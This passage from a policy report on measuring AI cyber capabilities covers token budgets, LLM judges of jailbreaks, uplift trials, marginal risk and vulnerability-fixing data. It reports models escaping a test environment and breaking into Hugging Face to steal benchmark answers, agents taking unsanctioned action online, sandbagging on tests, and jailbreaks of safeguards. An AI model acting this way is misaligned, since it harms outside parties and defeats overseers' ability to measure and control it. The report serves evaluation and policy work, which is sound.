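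As a rough rule, each doubling of the token budget adds the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5 percent at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent at 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If a policy required action at 20 percent, this model would reach that threshold at about 14 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 10 million would report that it was below the threshold.

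The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons double every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, they double about every 2.9 months at the larger one. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has added longer tasks, because the longest task in the suite it described in May takes an expert 12 hours.

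Attackers could afford budgets of this size. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Irregular has proposed reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If ten attempts cost $10 each and three succeed, the cost per success is about $33. This figure tends to fall as testers increase the token budget from a very low level, then rise once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway.

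A low-budget score is still useful for judging what poorly funded attackers could do. But the same money buys more runs of a cheaper model. Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW says cheaper models given more time can now overtake the leading ones (Johnson, 2026, *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*).

### Safeguards and the judge of success

Testers who want to measure capability have to turn the safeguards off, or they may mistake a refusal for an inability.

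A program can check whether an attempt at a capture-the-flag task succeeded, but many tests of safeguards use another language model as the judge. Riegler and colleagues found that such a judge can be badly wrong.

Researchers used five copies of a small open-weight model to write jailbreaks, inputs meant to get around a model's safeguards. The targets were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each received 225 attempts across three tasks: instructions for explosives, a phishing email and breaking into a computer. Each target model judged the other's answers. One of the researchers then read every answer the judge had counted as a success, looking for concrete steps someone could use to cause harm.

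| Share of 225 attempts | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful according to the automated judge | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Usable harmful content on manual checking | 45.8% | 0% |

GPT-4o often misclassified Claude's neatly structured refusals as compliance. An agency that rejected every model with a jailbreak rate above 30 percent would have rejected both and missed the difference between them.

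The result of zero depends on a single human annotator, who read each answer once and kept no record of the decisions, so nobody can say how often a second reader would have agreed. The annotator also skipped the answers that the judge had scored as failures, some of which could have been harmful.

As a check, Riegler and colleagues ran three automated graders with a published scoring guide. All three rated Claude as less harmful than GPT-4o, but they counted between 1.9 and 11.6 percent of Claude's answers as harmful, partly because the guide gives credit for partial compliance. Newer models had replaced both by mid-2026, so the percentages are of little use today. But an automated judge can make more mistakes about one model than another, which makes its rankings unreliable.

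### How much the model contributed

In a separate experiment, Riegler and colleagues measured how much of a system's success came from its model. They wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it, each of a different type. Their system paired a model of 1.2 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, with several handmade components. These included rules that search code for suspicious patterns, test inputs likely to cause crashes, and a step that corrects the labels on findings.

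The full pipeline found all nine planted flaws. Without the handmade components, the model found none by crash verification, because none of its inputs made the program crash at a planted flaw. It still pointed to the right line of code for two flaws and named the type correctly for one.

Comparing 9 with 0 somewhat overstates the gap. The pipeline's nine include flaws it found by analyzing the code, while the zero counts only crashes. One planted flaw was a password written into the code, which would not normally crash anything. If flaws found by either method count, the comparison is 9 to 2. That is still a large difference, and most of it comes from conventional tools. Pattern rules and handmade inputs accounted for seven of the nine flaws. The only flaw credited to the model had also been found by another part of the pipeline.

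Riegler and colleagues call this a case study. They had revised the pipeline through five versions against the same nine flaws, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on other software. An early version read the answers from comments in the code and scored a false 100 percent. They also didn't vary the size of the model, so they can't say whether a stronger one would have needed the handmade parts. The experiment does show that a report crediting this model alone with finding the nine flaws would have been wrong.

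### Should regulators assess systems or models?

Results like these have led to an argument that regulators should assess whole systems instead of models. Riegler and colleagues take a milder position and want both. The argument has four premises:

1. What an attacker can do depends on the whole system. AgentFlow's results support this. So does APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), in which a researcher used a purpose-built harness to reproduce a leading model's vulnerability finds with other commercial and open-weight models.
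2. A developer's test gives only a lower bound on what its model can do, because it covers only the setups the developer tried.
3. Rules should follow whatever determines the danger. A rule based on the model's score alone would miss a permitted model in an excellent harness.
4. The duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it and can foresee what it will do. That is often the builder of the harness, whom EU law doesn't clearly cover. The European Commission treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute, and a harness takes none.

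Those who favor restricting models reply that the model is the only component a regulator can readily identify and restrict. Few companies can train a leading model, and those that keep their models on their own servers can cut off customers. A harness is ordinary software that a small team can write and share, so a licensing rule for harnesses would restrict security companies but not criminals. The second premise also supports restricting models, because limiting access is a reasonable precaution if developers can't know what others will get out of a model.

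Riegler and colleagues accept much of this. The duty they propose would apply to the testers, integrators and buyers who produce or rely on scores, and they still consider restrictions on models necessary.

How far a good harness can make up for a weak model remains in dispute. The experiment with the nine flaws can't settle this, because the model contributed so little. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, which suggests the model still matters a great deal against hard targets. It therefore makes sense to restrict models, but to base the decision on tests of the best systems testers can build around them. The finding should also name the system tested, which matters in cases like the US export directive of June 2026, reportedly triggered by one particular way of prompting a model.

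### Scores that are too high or too low

Contamination inflates scores, and it can enter through the harness as well as through training data. *MetaVul* (2026) uses AI agents to design harnesses for detecting vulnerabilities. It withheld the final test data from these agents because real improvement would otherwise have been indistinguishable from memorization. Lenient grading also inflates scores. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor Index* found a task that a model could pass by writing in the expected value instead of computing it.

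Other faults make scores too low. Terminal-Bench examined the hardest candidate tasks from more than 30 benchmarks and rejected about a third of them as broken. Some of the broken tasks marked correct solutions as wrong, and others could not be completed. Harnesses that search for vulnerabilities can also lose results. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) points out that a report with no findings usually looks the same whether the code is clean, the model missed the flaw or the harness discarded it.

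A model may also recognize a test and hold back, which a larger budget would not correct. Riegler and colleagues cite *AI Sandbagging* (2025), by van der Weij and colleagues, as evidence that language models can strategically underperform on tests of their abilities. Testers can read the transcripts for signs that the model suspected a test, and AISI's *Science of Evaluations* includes work on transcript analysis. But a model that holds back without mentioning it would be hard to catch.

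Contamination is most likely on old public tasks, and small budgets lower scores most on long tasks. The same model can therefore look too strong on one test and too weak on another, so officials can't assume that these errors cancel out.

### Testing as a hazard

To measure offensive capability, testers tell a model to attack something, usually with its safeguards off. If they don't contain the model properly, it can harm outsiders. This happened in July 2026 during an internal OpenAI test that used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities.

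According to OpenAI (2026), the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. They escaped their isolated test environment and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. They then broke into its systems and took solutions from its production database. OpenAI says all the evidence suggests that the models were narrowly focused on solving the test.

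Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the company's public models or datasets. When staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used an open-weight model instead.

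If nobody had noticed, the models could have used the stolen answers to score higher without the skill that ExploitGym is meant to measure. But breaking into a real company was itself strong evidence of capability, which an ExploitGym score would not have reflected.

Later that month, agents in 10 of 122 AISI test runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the internet. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the AISI technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. OpenAI noted in its account of the tests that AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use that access.

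In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and monitoring that can interrupt a run. It also promised to recommend security controls for outside testers. These measures reduce the danger, but a model may also score lower if it can't use tools that a real attacker could download.

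### What to demand beside a score

A policymaker who receives a score should ask for these facts with it:

- the exact versions of the model and the harness, with the tools, memory and hints the model had, including whether the testers told it where the flaw was
- the limits on tokens, turns, time and money, the scores at several budgets, and whether the score was still rising when the test stopped
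- the number of attempts and successes, whether the headline figure is for one attempt or the best of several, and what feedback the model received along the way
- which safeguards were on, with separate results for on and off if the public will use the model through its developer's servers
- who or what judged success, how many people checked the judgments, and how often they agreed
- how the same model does in a plain harness, and how a weaker model does in the same harness
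- when the tasks and their solutions became public, and whether anyone tuned the harness on them
- how many failures the testers examined, and how many of those involved refusals, broken tasks or signs that the model recognized the test
- the cost per success
- what network access the model had, how the testers contained it, and whether it did anything outside the test

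## Uplift and marginal risk: what a model adds to an attacker's means

A model can be very good at hacking and still add little danger if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Uplift is how much better people do with an AI system than without it. Autonomy is how much of a task the system can complete without a person. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds to what attackers can already do by other means.

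Suppose a new member of the gang that attacked the hospital can take over the imaging server with a model's help but not without it. The model gives that person a large uplift. If it does the whole job from a single instruction, it is also highly autonomous. But if last year's public models could do the job just as well, the model's marginal risk is close to zero.

A gang's best hacker may learn nothing from a model but still use it to attack ten hospitals in the time it used to take to attack one. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call this throughput uplift in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They distinguish it from capability uplift, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks.

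### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial is an experiment on people, much like the trial of a new drug:

1. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, such as novices with no hacking experience.
2. They assign each person at random either to a group that may use the AI system or to a control group that may not. Apart from chance, the groups then differ only in their access to the system.
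3. They choose the baseline tools that everyone may use, such as web search and standard security programs.
4. They give both groups the same tasks and time limit, and count who succeeds. The uplift is the difference between the two success rates.

Without random assignment, it is hard to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of who uses it. In NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest, about 73 percent of AI-assisted teams finished at least one challenge, compared with 46 percent of human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. But the teams chose their own category, so part of the 27-point gap may exist because more motivated or skilled teams were more likely to choose AI.

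What an uplift trial measures depends on which tools the control group can use. If the control group has no AI, the trial measures what AI adds for people without it, but attackers can already use AI. To measure what a new model adds to the models already on the market, researchers would need to give the control group one of those models. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies, and found no common practice for what control groups could use. Some had only basic web search, while others could consult human experts or use other software.

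The experts described several other weaknesses. The participants are students and professionals because real criminals don't volunteer. Members of the control group may secretly use AI, so some researchers lend them restricted laptops or offer amnesty to those who admit it afterward. Developers also update their models without notice, and one expert preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that the same model had started refusing many more requests. Researchers can test only a few routes to an attack, so a trial that finds no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

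Most trials are also small. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the experts had 110 participants. Suppose a trial has 40 novices in each group, and 15 succeed with AI and 8 without. The success rates are 37.5 and 20 percent, so the uplift is 17.5 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance, is

√(0.375 × 0.625 / 40 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 40) ≈ 0.099

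or about 10 points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −2 to 37 points. Because it includes zero, the uplift is not statistically significant, but the trial can't rule out a very large uplift either.

### RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots

AISI commissioned RAND, a US research organization, to run an uplift trial on hacking between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part, half with access to AI models and half without. They ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, but none were meant to represent expert hackers. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

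The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND arranged them into three end-to-end attack chains. Aguirre and colleagues generally found no statistically significant uplift in completing a whole chain at any skill level. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

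As the example with 40 novices shows, an uplift of 18 points can be real but statistically insignificant. The limited gain for novices came mostly on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI seemed to give people the basic skills or the motivation to carry on.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant either, and they are harder to interpret than the completion rates. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but it does not make the people who finished comparable, because AI may have helped some slower participants finish who otherwise would not have.

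The models also had their safeguards on. Half of the participants with AI access were refused at least once, and 40 percent of those had to follow up three or more times. The results therefore reflect both the models' capabilities and their refusals. Attackers using models without safeguards might have gained more.

### The retest with Claude Code

RAND published the trial on May 28, 2026. Four weeks later it published a retest of the same challenges with AI agents in place of the participants. The retest, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands and work through a task by itself. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20.

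The researchers gave instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The people in the trial had almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours and help from the best chatbots of August 2025.

This makes the trial obsolete as a guide to risk. Its most reassuring result, that nearly everyone failed the harder chains, came from people who had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves. An agent runs the commands, reads the errors and tries again. An official who relied on the trial when it came out would have understood the previous summer's tools fairly well but badly misjudged what anyone could buy by April. Paskov and colleagues point out that an uplift trial, unlike an automated benchmark, can't simply be rerun on a new model, because researchers have to recruit new people each time.

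The retest measured autonomy, though, not uplift. It had no human participants, so it didn't test whether a novice could install the program, give it sensible instructions and notice when it was stuck. Sperisen and colleagues think most of that barrier is falling quickly, partly because chatbots can help with the installation. They also saw one model save time and money by using progress that another model had already made on the target, so some of the times and costs may be lower than they would have been on a clean system.

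Neither study had defenders who could notice an attack and respond. Neither covered choosing a victim, avoiding arrest or collecting a ransom, and neither measured how much the same tools help defenders. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, but warn that this is expensive and that the results will depend on the defenders' skill.

The two studies also did not compare a new model with the tools already available. Even a perfect score on RAND's challenges would not show how much harm officials could prevent by keeping a particular model off the market.

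### Calculating marginal risk

In its simplest form, the expected harm from a kind of attack over a year is

attempts × success rate × harm per success

Marginal risk is this figure with the new model available, minus the same figure without it.

In an invented case, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on hospitals, and each success costs $1 million. Twenty attempts succeed with old tools, 28 with tools that are already public (including earlier AI models), and 30 with the new model.

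| Attackers' means | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tools only | 1,000 | 2.0% | 20 | $20 million |
| Tools already public | 1,000 | 2.8% | 28 | $28 million |
| New model | 1,000 | 3.0% | 30 | $30 million |
| New model, attacks also become cheaper | 1,500 | 3.0% | 45 | $45 million |

The new model adds 2 of the 10 successes. The other 8 would happen even if its developer never released it. Comparing the new model with the old tools would attribute all 10 to it, which is five times the harm that withholding it could prevent.

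This holds only if attackers make the same number of attempts. If the new model makes attacks so cheap that attackers make 1,500 attempts, 45 succeed and the model adds 17 successful attacks. An uplift trial can't detect this increase in attempts, because the researchers decide how many people attempt the task. It also can't show whether attackers would target larger hospitals and do more damage each time.

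Even the difference in success rates is too small to measure directly. Researchers would need about 110,000 attempts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of telling a success rate of 3.0 percent from one of 2.8 percent. In practice, analysts estimate marginal risk at this scale using expert judgment, with test results as one input.

The comparison can also hide a rise in the total number of successful attacks. Suppose five developers release models one after another, and each model adds 2 successes to the previous total. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet successful attacks rise from 28 to 38. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" effect and adds that developers use different baselines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score for risk tolerance partly because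 the company's revised framework allows it to justify deployment by comparing its model's added risk with its competitors'. Reporting the total alongside the marginal figure would show the increase.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open-weight models with existing tools and proprietary models.

### Two frameworks from 2025 and what followed

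To get from test scores to risk, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) proposed in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that evaluators also ask whether attackers would adopt a capability and how much damage they could do with it. They expected attackers to adopt a tool that cuts costs, reaches many victims at once, requires little skill or helps them get past defenses. The damage would depend on who the attackers were, whether the method was new, and whether it brought in people who couldn't have attacked before.

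Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example was phishing, the use of deceptive messages. The FBI's complaint center recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A capability test might have led people to expect a surge, because language models write such emails cheaply and fluently. Lukošiūtė and Swanda thought that the work of writing emails had probably not been what limited phishing, although they allowed that attackers might just be slow to adopt the technology.

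Google DeepMind's framework, by Rodriguez and colleagues, is meant to identify the stages of an attack where AI reduces the time, money or expertise an attacker needs. They drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, assembled seven typical patterns of attack, and looked for the bottlenecks in each, meaning the stages that need the most of these resources. If an attack costs $100,000, including $80,000 to develop an exploit and $1,000 to write emails, a model that writes the emails for free saves the attacker 1 percent. A model that halves the cost of the exploit saves 40 percent.

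Rodriguez and colleagues also tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges. They concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. That finding is now of historical interest, but evaluators can still apply the method to newer models.

Both proposals ask for numbers that hardly anyone had. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a group that includes Swanda, tried to supply them. They modeled nine kinds of attack using the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. This is the marginal-risk formula with attempts split into two factors. The work has three main stages:

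1. They estimate each factor for a world with little or no AI, using past incidents and expert review.
2. Experts estimate how the factors would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine human experts did this for one kind of attack, and language models playing the part of experts produced estimates at scale.
3. A computer draws many random combinations of values from the ranges the experts gave, which produces a range for the total harm.

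In seven of the nine risk models, the AI of 2025 increased the expected harm. No single factor explained the increase across the models. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published them so that experts who disagree can identify which estimate they think is wrong.

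Their baseline also differs from the one a release decision needs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper, defines marginal risk as the risk that language models add to a world without them. By that definition, the baseline in the invented case would be the old tools and the marginal risk would be 10 successes, even though keeping the new model off the market would prevent only 2. Two reports can therefore give very different figures for "marginal risk" based on the same facts.

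How much a model adds also depends on who the attacker is, since a foreign intelligence service already has much of what a model could offer a teenager. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that testers first describe the attacker's technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and available time.

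### The export directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a dispute over marginal risk took a widely used model off the market. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive work.

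On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that both models were now subject to export controls, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The order covered all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. The government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the think tank CNAS.

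The reported trigger was a jailbreak by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

In its defense, Anthropic compared Fable 5 with the baseline of what other models could already do. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that all eight other models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a group of prominent security experts also argued that weaker models had the same issue.

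By contrast, a senior government official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. The outlet's article *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details in their first call, had asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

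In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. He testified that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was CAISI's role. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said the law didn't require them to.

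The two sides compared different things with the baseline. Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had produced in Amazon's report. On that comparison, attackers in the invented case who could already manage 28 successes would still manage 28. The official was referring to everything the jailbreak could produce. If it opened up the full abilities of Mythos 5, the relevant comparison is between Mythos 5 and the best public models, and the gap could be large.

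Anthropic's tests are good evidence on the question it asked, and any laboratory with the report could repeat them. But they don't rule out that the same technique could produce something worse on a harder target. To find out, testers would have to use it on tasks that Mythos 5 can solve and other public models can't. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published account gives no results from such a test. The officials' remarks, as reported, don't compare Mythos with other models either.

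CAISI's tests also leave open how much an attacker gains by getting around the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and an improved version and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong," but that describes how hard they are to get around. CNAS notes that, by Anthropic's own report, AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

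The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations on June 26. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5," according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If Anthropic was right about the baseline, the filter inconvenienced programmers for very little reduction in risk.

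### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. A finding's level depends on its scores on four axes.

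| Axis | What it rates | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond existing tools | Public tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large boost to experts |
| Breadth | How many different tasks it works on | One vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort a working attack takes | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
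| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of it | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The axes correspond loosely to the marginal-risk formula. Capability gain affects the success rate, and the other three affect how many attacks people can attempt. Harm per success has no axis of its own, although the top score for capability gain requires severe consequences.

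Raters add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the finding goes straight to level 0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Riegler and colleagues say the gain counts as zero only if a public tool produces an equivalent result in a reasonable time, in an equivalent harness and without extra expert help. These conditions prevent a developer from dismissing a jailbreak because a weaker model achieved the same result after a specialist had pointed it to the flaw.

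Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. When the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that led a model to find it, when no other tool could, would have received a serious rating. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Rating jailbreaks this way is sensible for deciding which to fix first, but it means that ratings can fall while attackers' overall abilities rise, as with the five developers who each added 2 successes.

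On this scale, the rating for the finding in the June dispute depends on whose account is right. It would be 0 on Anthropic's account, in which there was no capability gain, and much higher on the official's, in which the gain was large and the technique worked on many tasks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a scale that would give the finding a 0 if its own account were accepted, so governments would want someone else to do the scoring.

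A few days earlier, CNAS had proposed that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before the government decides how to respond. Its four axes for assessing jailbreaks largely overlap with Anthropic's, but include whether a jailbreak still works during long tasks that an agent carries out by itself.

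## Defensive capability: finding, fixing and detecting

Defensive capability is a set of separate abilities, and a model can be excellent at one without making anyone safer. To protect its imaging server before an attack, the hospital needs someone to find the flaw, confirm it is real, write a correct fix and install it. If the gang gets in anyway, the hospital has to detect the intrusion and then recover.

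| Ability | What to measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Share of known flaws found on a fixed budget | A raw count of new flaws rises with spending |
| Confirming | Share of reports that are valid, and review time per report | Reviewers and maintainers may disagree about what is valid |
| Fixing | Share of fixes that remove the flaw and break nothing else | A fix may block the testers' attack but leave the cause |
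| Installing | Share of affected machines running the fix after a set number of days | The deadline may be longer than attackers need |
| Detecting | Share of intrusions caught, time taken, and false alarms per day | A system that flags everything catches every intruder |
| Recovering | Time until services return, and data lost | Good backups may matter more than the AI |

Finding more flaws can improve security, but the number found doesn't measure how secure a system is. A known but unfixed flaw still endangers a hospital that uses the software, and the report describing the flaw could leak. The number found also doesn't show how many remain. A team that finds 40 of a program's 50 flaws has done more for its users than a team that finds 400 of 5,000, because it leaves 10 to be found rather than 4,600.

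### A remediation funnel

Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports of possible flaws in software that hospitals use. Reviewers judge 70 percent of them valid, and the software's makers fix 60 percent of the valid ones. Half of those fixes reach most users within 30 days.

| Stage | Share that passes | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | – | 1,000 |
| Valid | 70% | 700 |
| Fixed | 60% | 420 |
| Fix widely installed within 30 days | 50% | 210 |

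The shares multiply, so losses at the other stages limit the gain from perfecting any one. If every report were valid, 300 flaws would make it through all the stages. If makers fixed every valid flaw, the figure would be 350, and if every fix reached most users in time, it would be 420. Installation has the most room for improvement, but a model has little influence on whether a hospital can take its server offline to install a fix.

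A better model mainly changes the number of reports, the share that are valid and the time it takes to draft a fix. Suppose a new model doubles the reports to 2,000. If the makers keep up, the final figure also doubles, to 420. If they can still fix only 420 flaws, the final figure stays at 210, and the number of valid reports waiting for a fix rises from 280 to 980.

A model that raised the share of valid reports from 70 to 95 percent might help such overworked makers more. They would have 250 fewer invalid reports to review in every thousand, and could spend the time saved on fixes.

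### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

The largest real-world example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to let selected organizations use Mythos Preview to secure their software. These organizations found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic based the figure on a survey of some of its partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The figure doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities were fixed.

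Anthropic has published much more detail about its own scans of open-source software, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. It keeps a running count on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The May figures below come from *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post that quotes an early version of the dashboard.

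| Open-source scans | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Nobody has reviewed most of the 37,966 candidates. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company's human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck. The 629 patches equal 1.7 percent of all candidates, but that percentage is a poor measure of how well maintainers are coping, because most candidates never reached them.

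Between May and November, the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, while the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. New reports explain some of the backlog, since maintainers normally have 90 days before Anthropic publishes the details, but not all of it. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22, 967 of those flaws (61 percent) would have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the 967 may not be real flaws, because Anthropic sent 1,129 of the early reports without an independent check. Anthropic may also have missed some patches.

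In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. If that average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slowest cases. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Companies that repair their own code can fix vulnerabilities faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to the fact that they didn't have to persuade an outside volunteer to read a report.

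The dashboard also doesn't track whether users install the fixes. It counts a flaw as patched once the software's maintainers have released a fix, and Anthropic warns that this doesn't guarantee wide installation.

### The dispute over the number of fixes

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counts far fewer fixes. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger. The ledger is a public list where each finding first appears as a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that the details haven't changed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), a trade press article, repeated VulnCheck's figure.

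Both 217 and 629 come from Anthropic's own records. Part of the gap may be due to timing, because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches. The two sources also show very different trends. According to the ledger, maintainers fixed only 15 more flaws between early September and early November. The dashboard shows about 208 more fixes, with the total rising to 629 from the 421 that Garrity (2026) recorded in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Finding is still far ahead of fixing by either count, since the number of candidates grew by nearly 12,000 over the same period.

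The delay also leads to duplicates. The ledger listed 2 duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Garrity had warned that the longer findings wait, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the same flaws. Late record-keeping may also explain part of the increase.

VulnCheck knows of attacks on only 2 of the 442 publicly numbered flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That suspicion is reasonable, but the number would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them.

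### What counts as a valid finding

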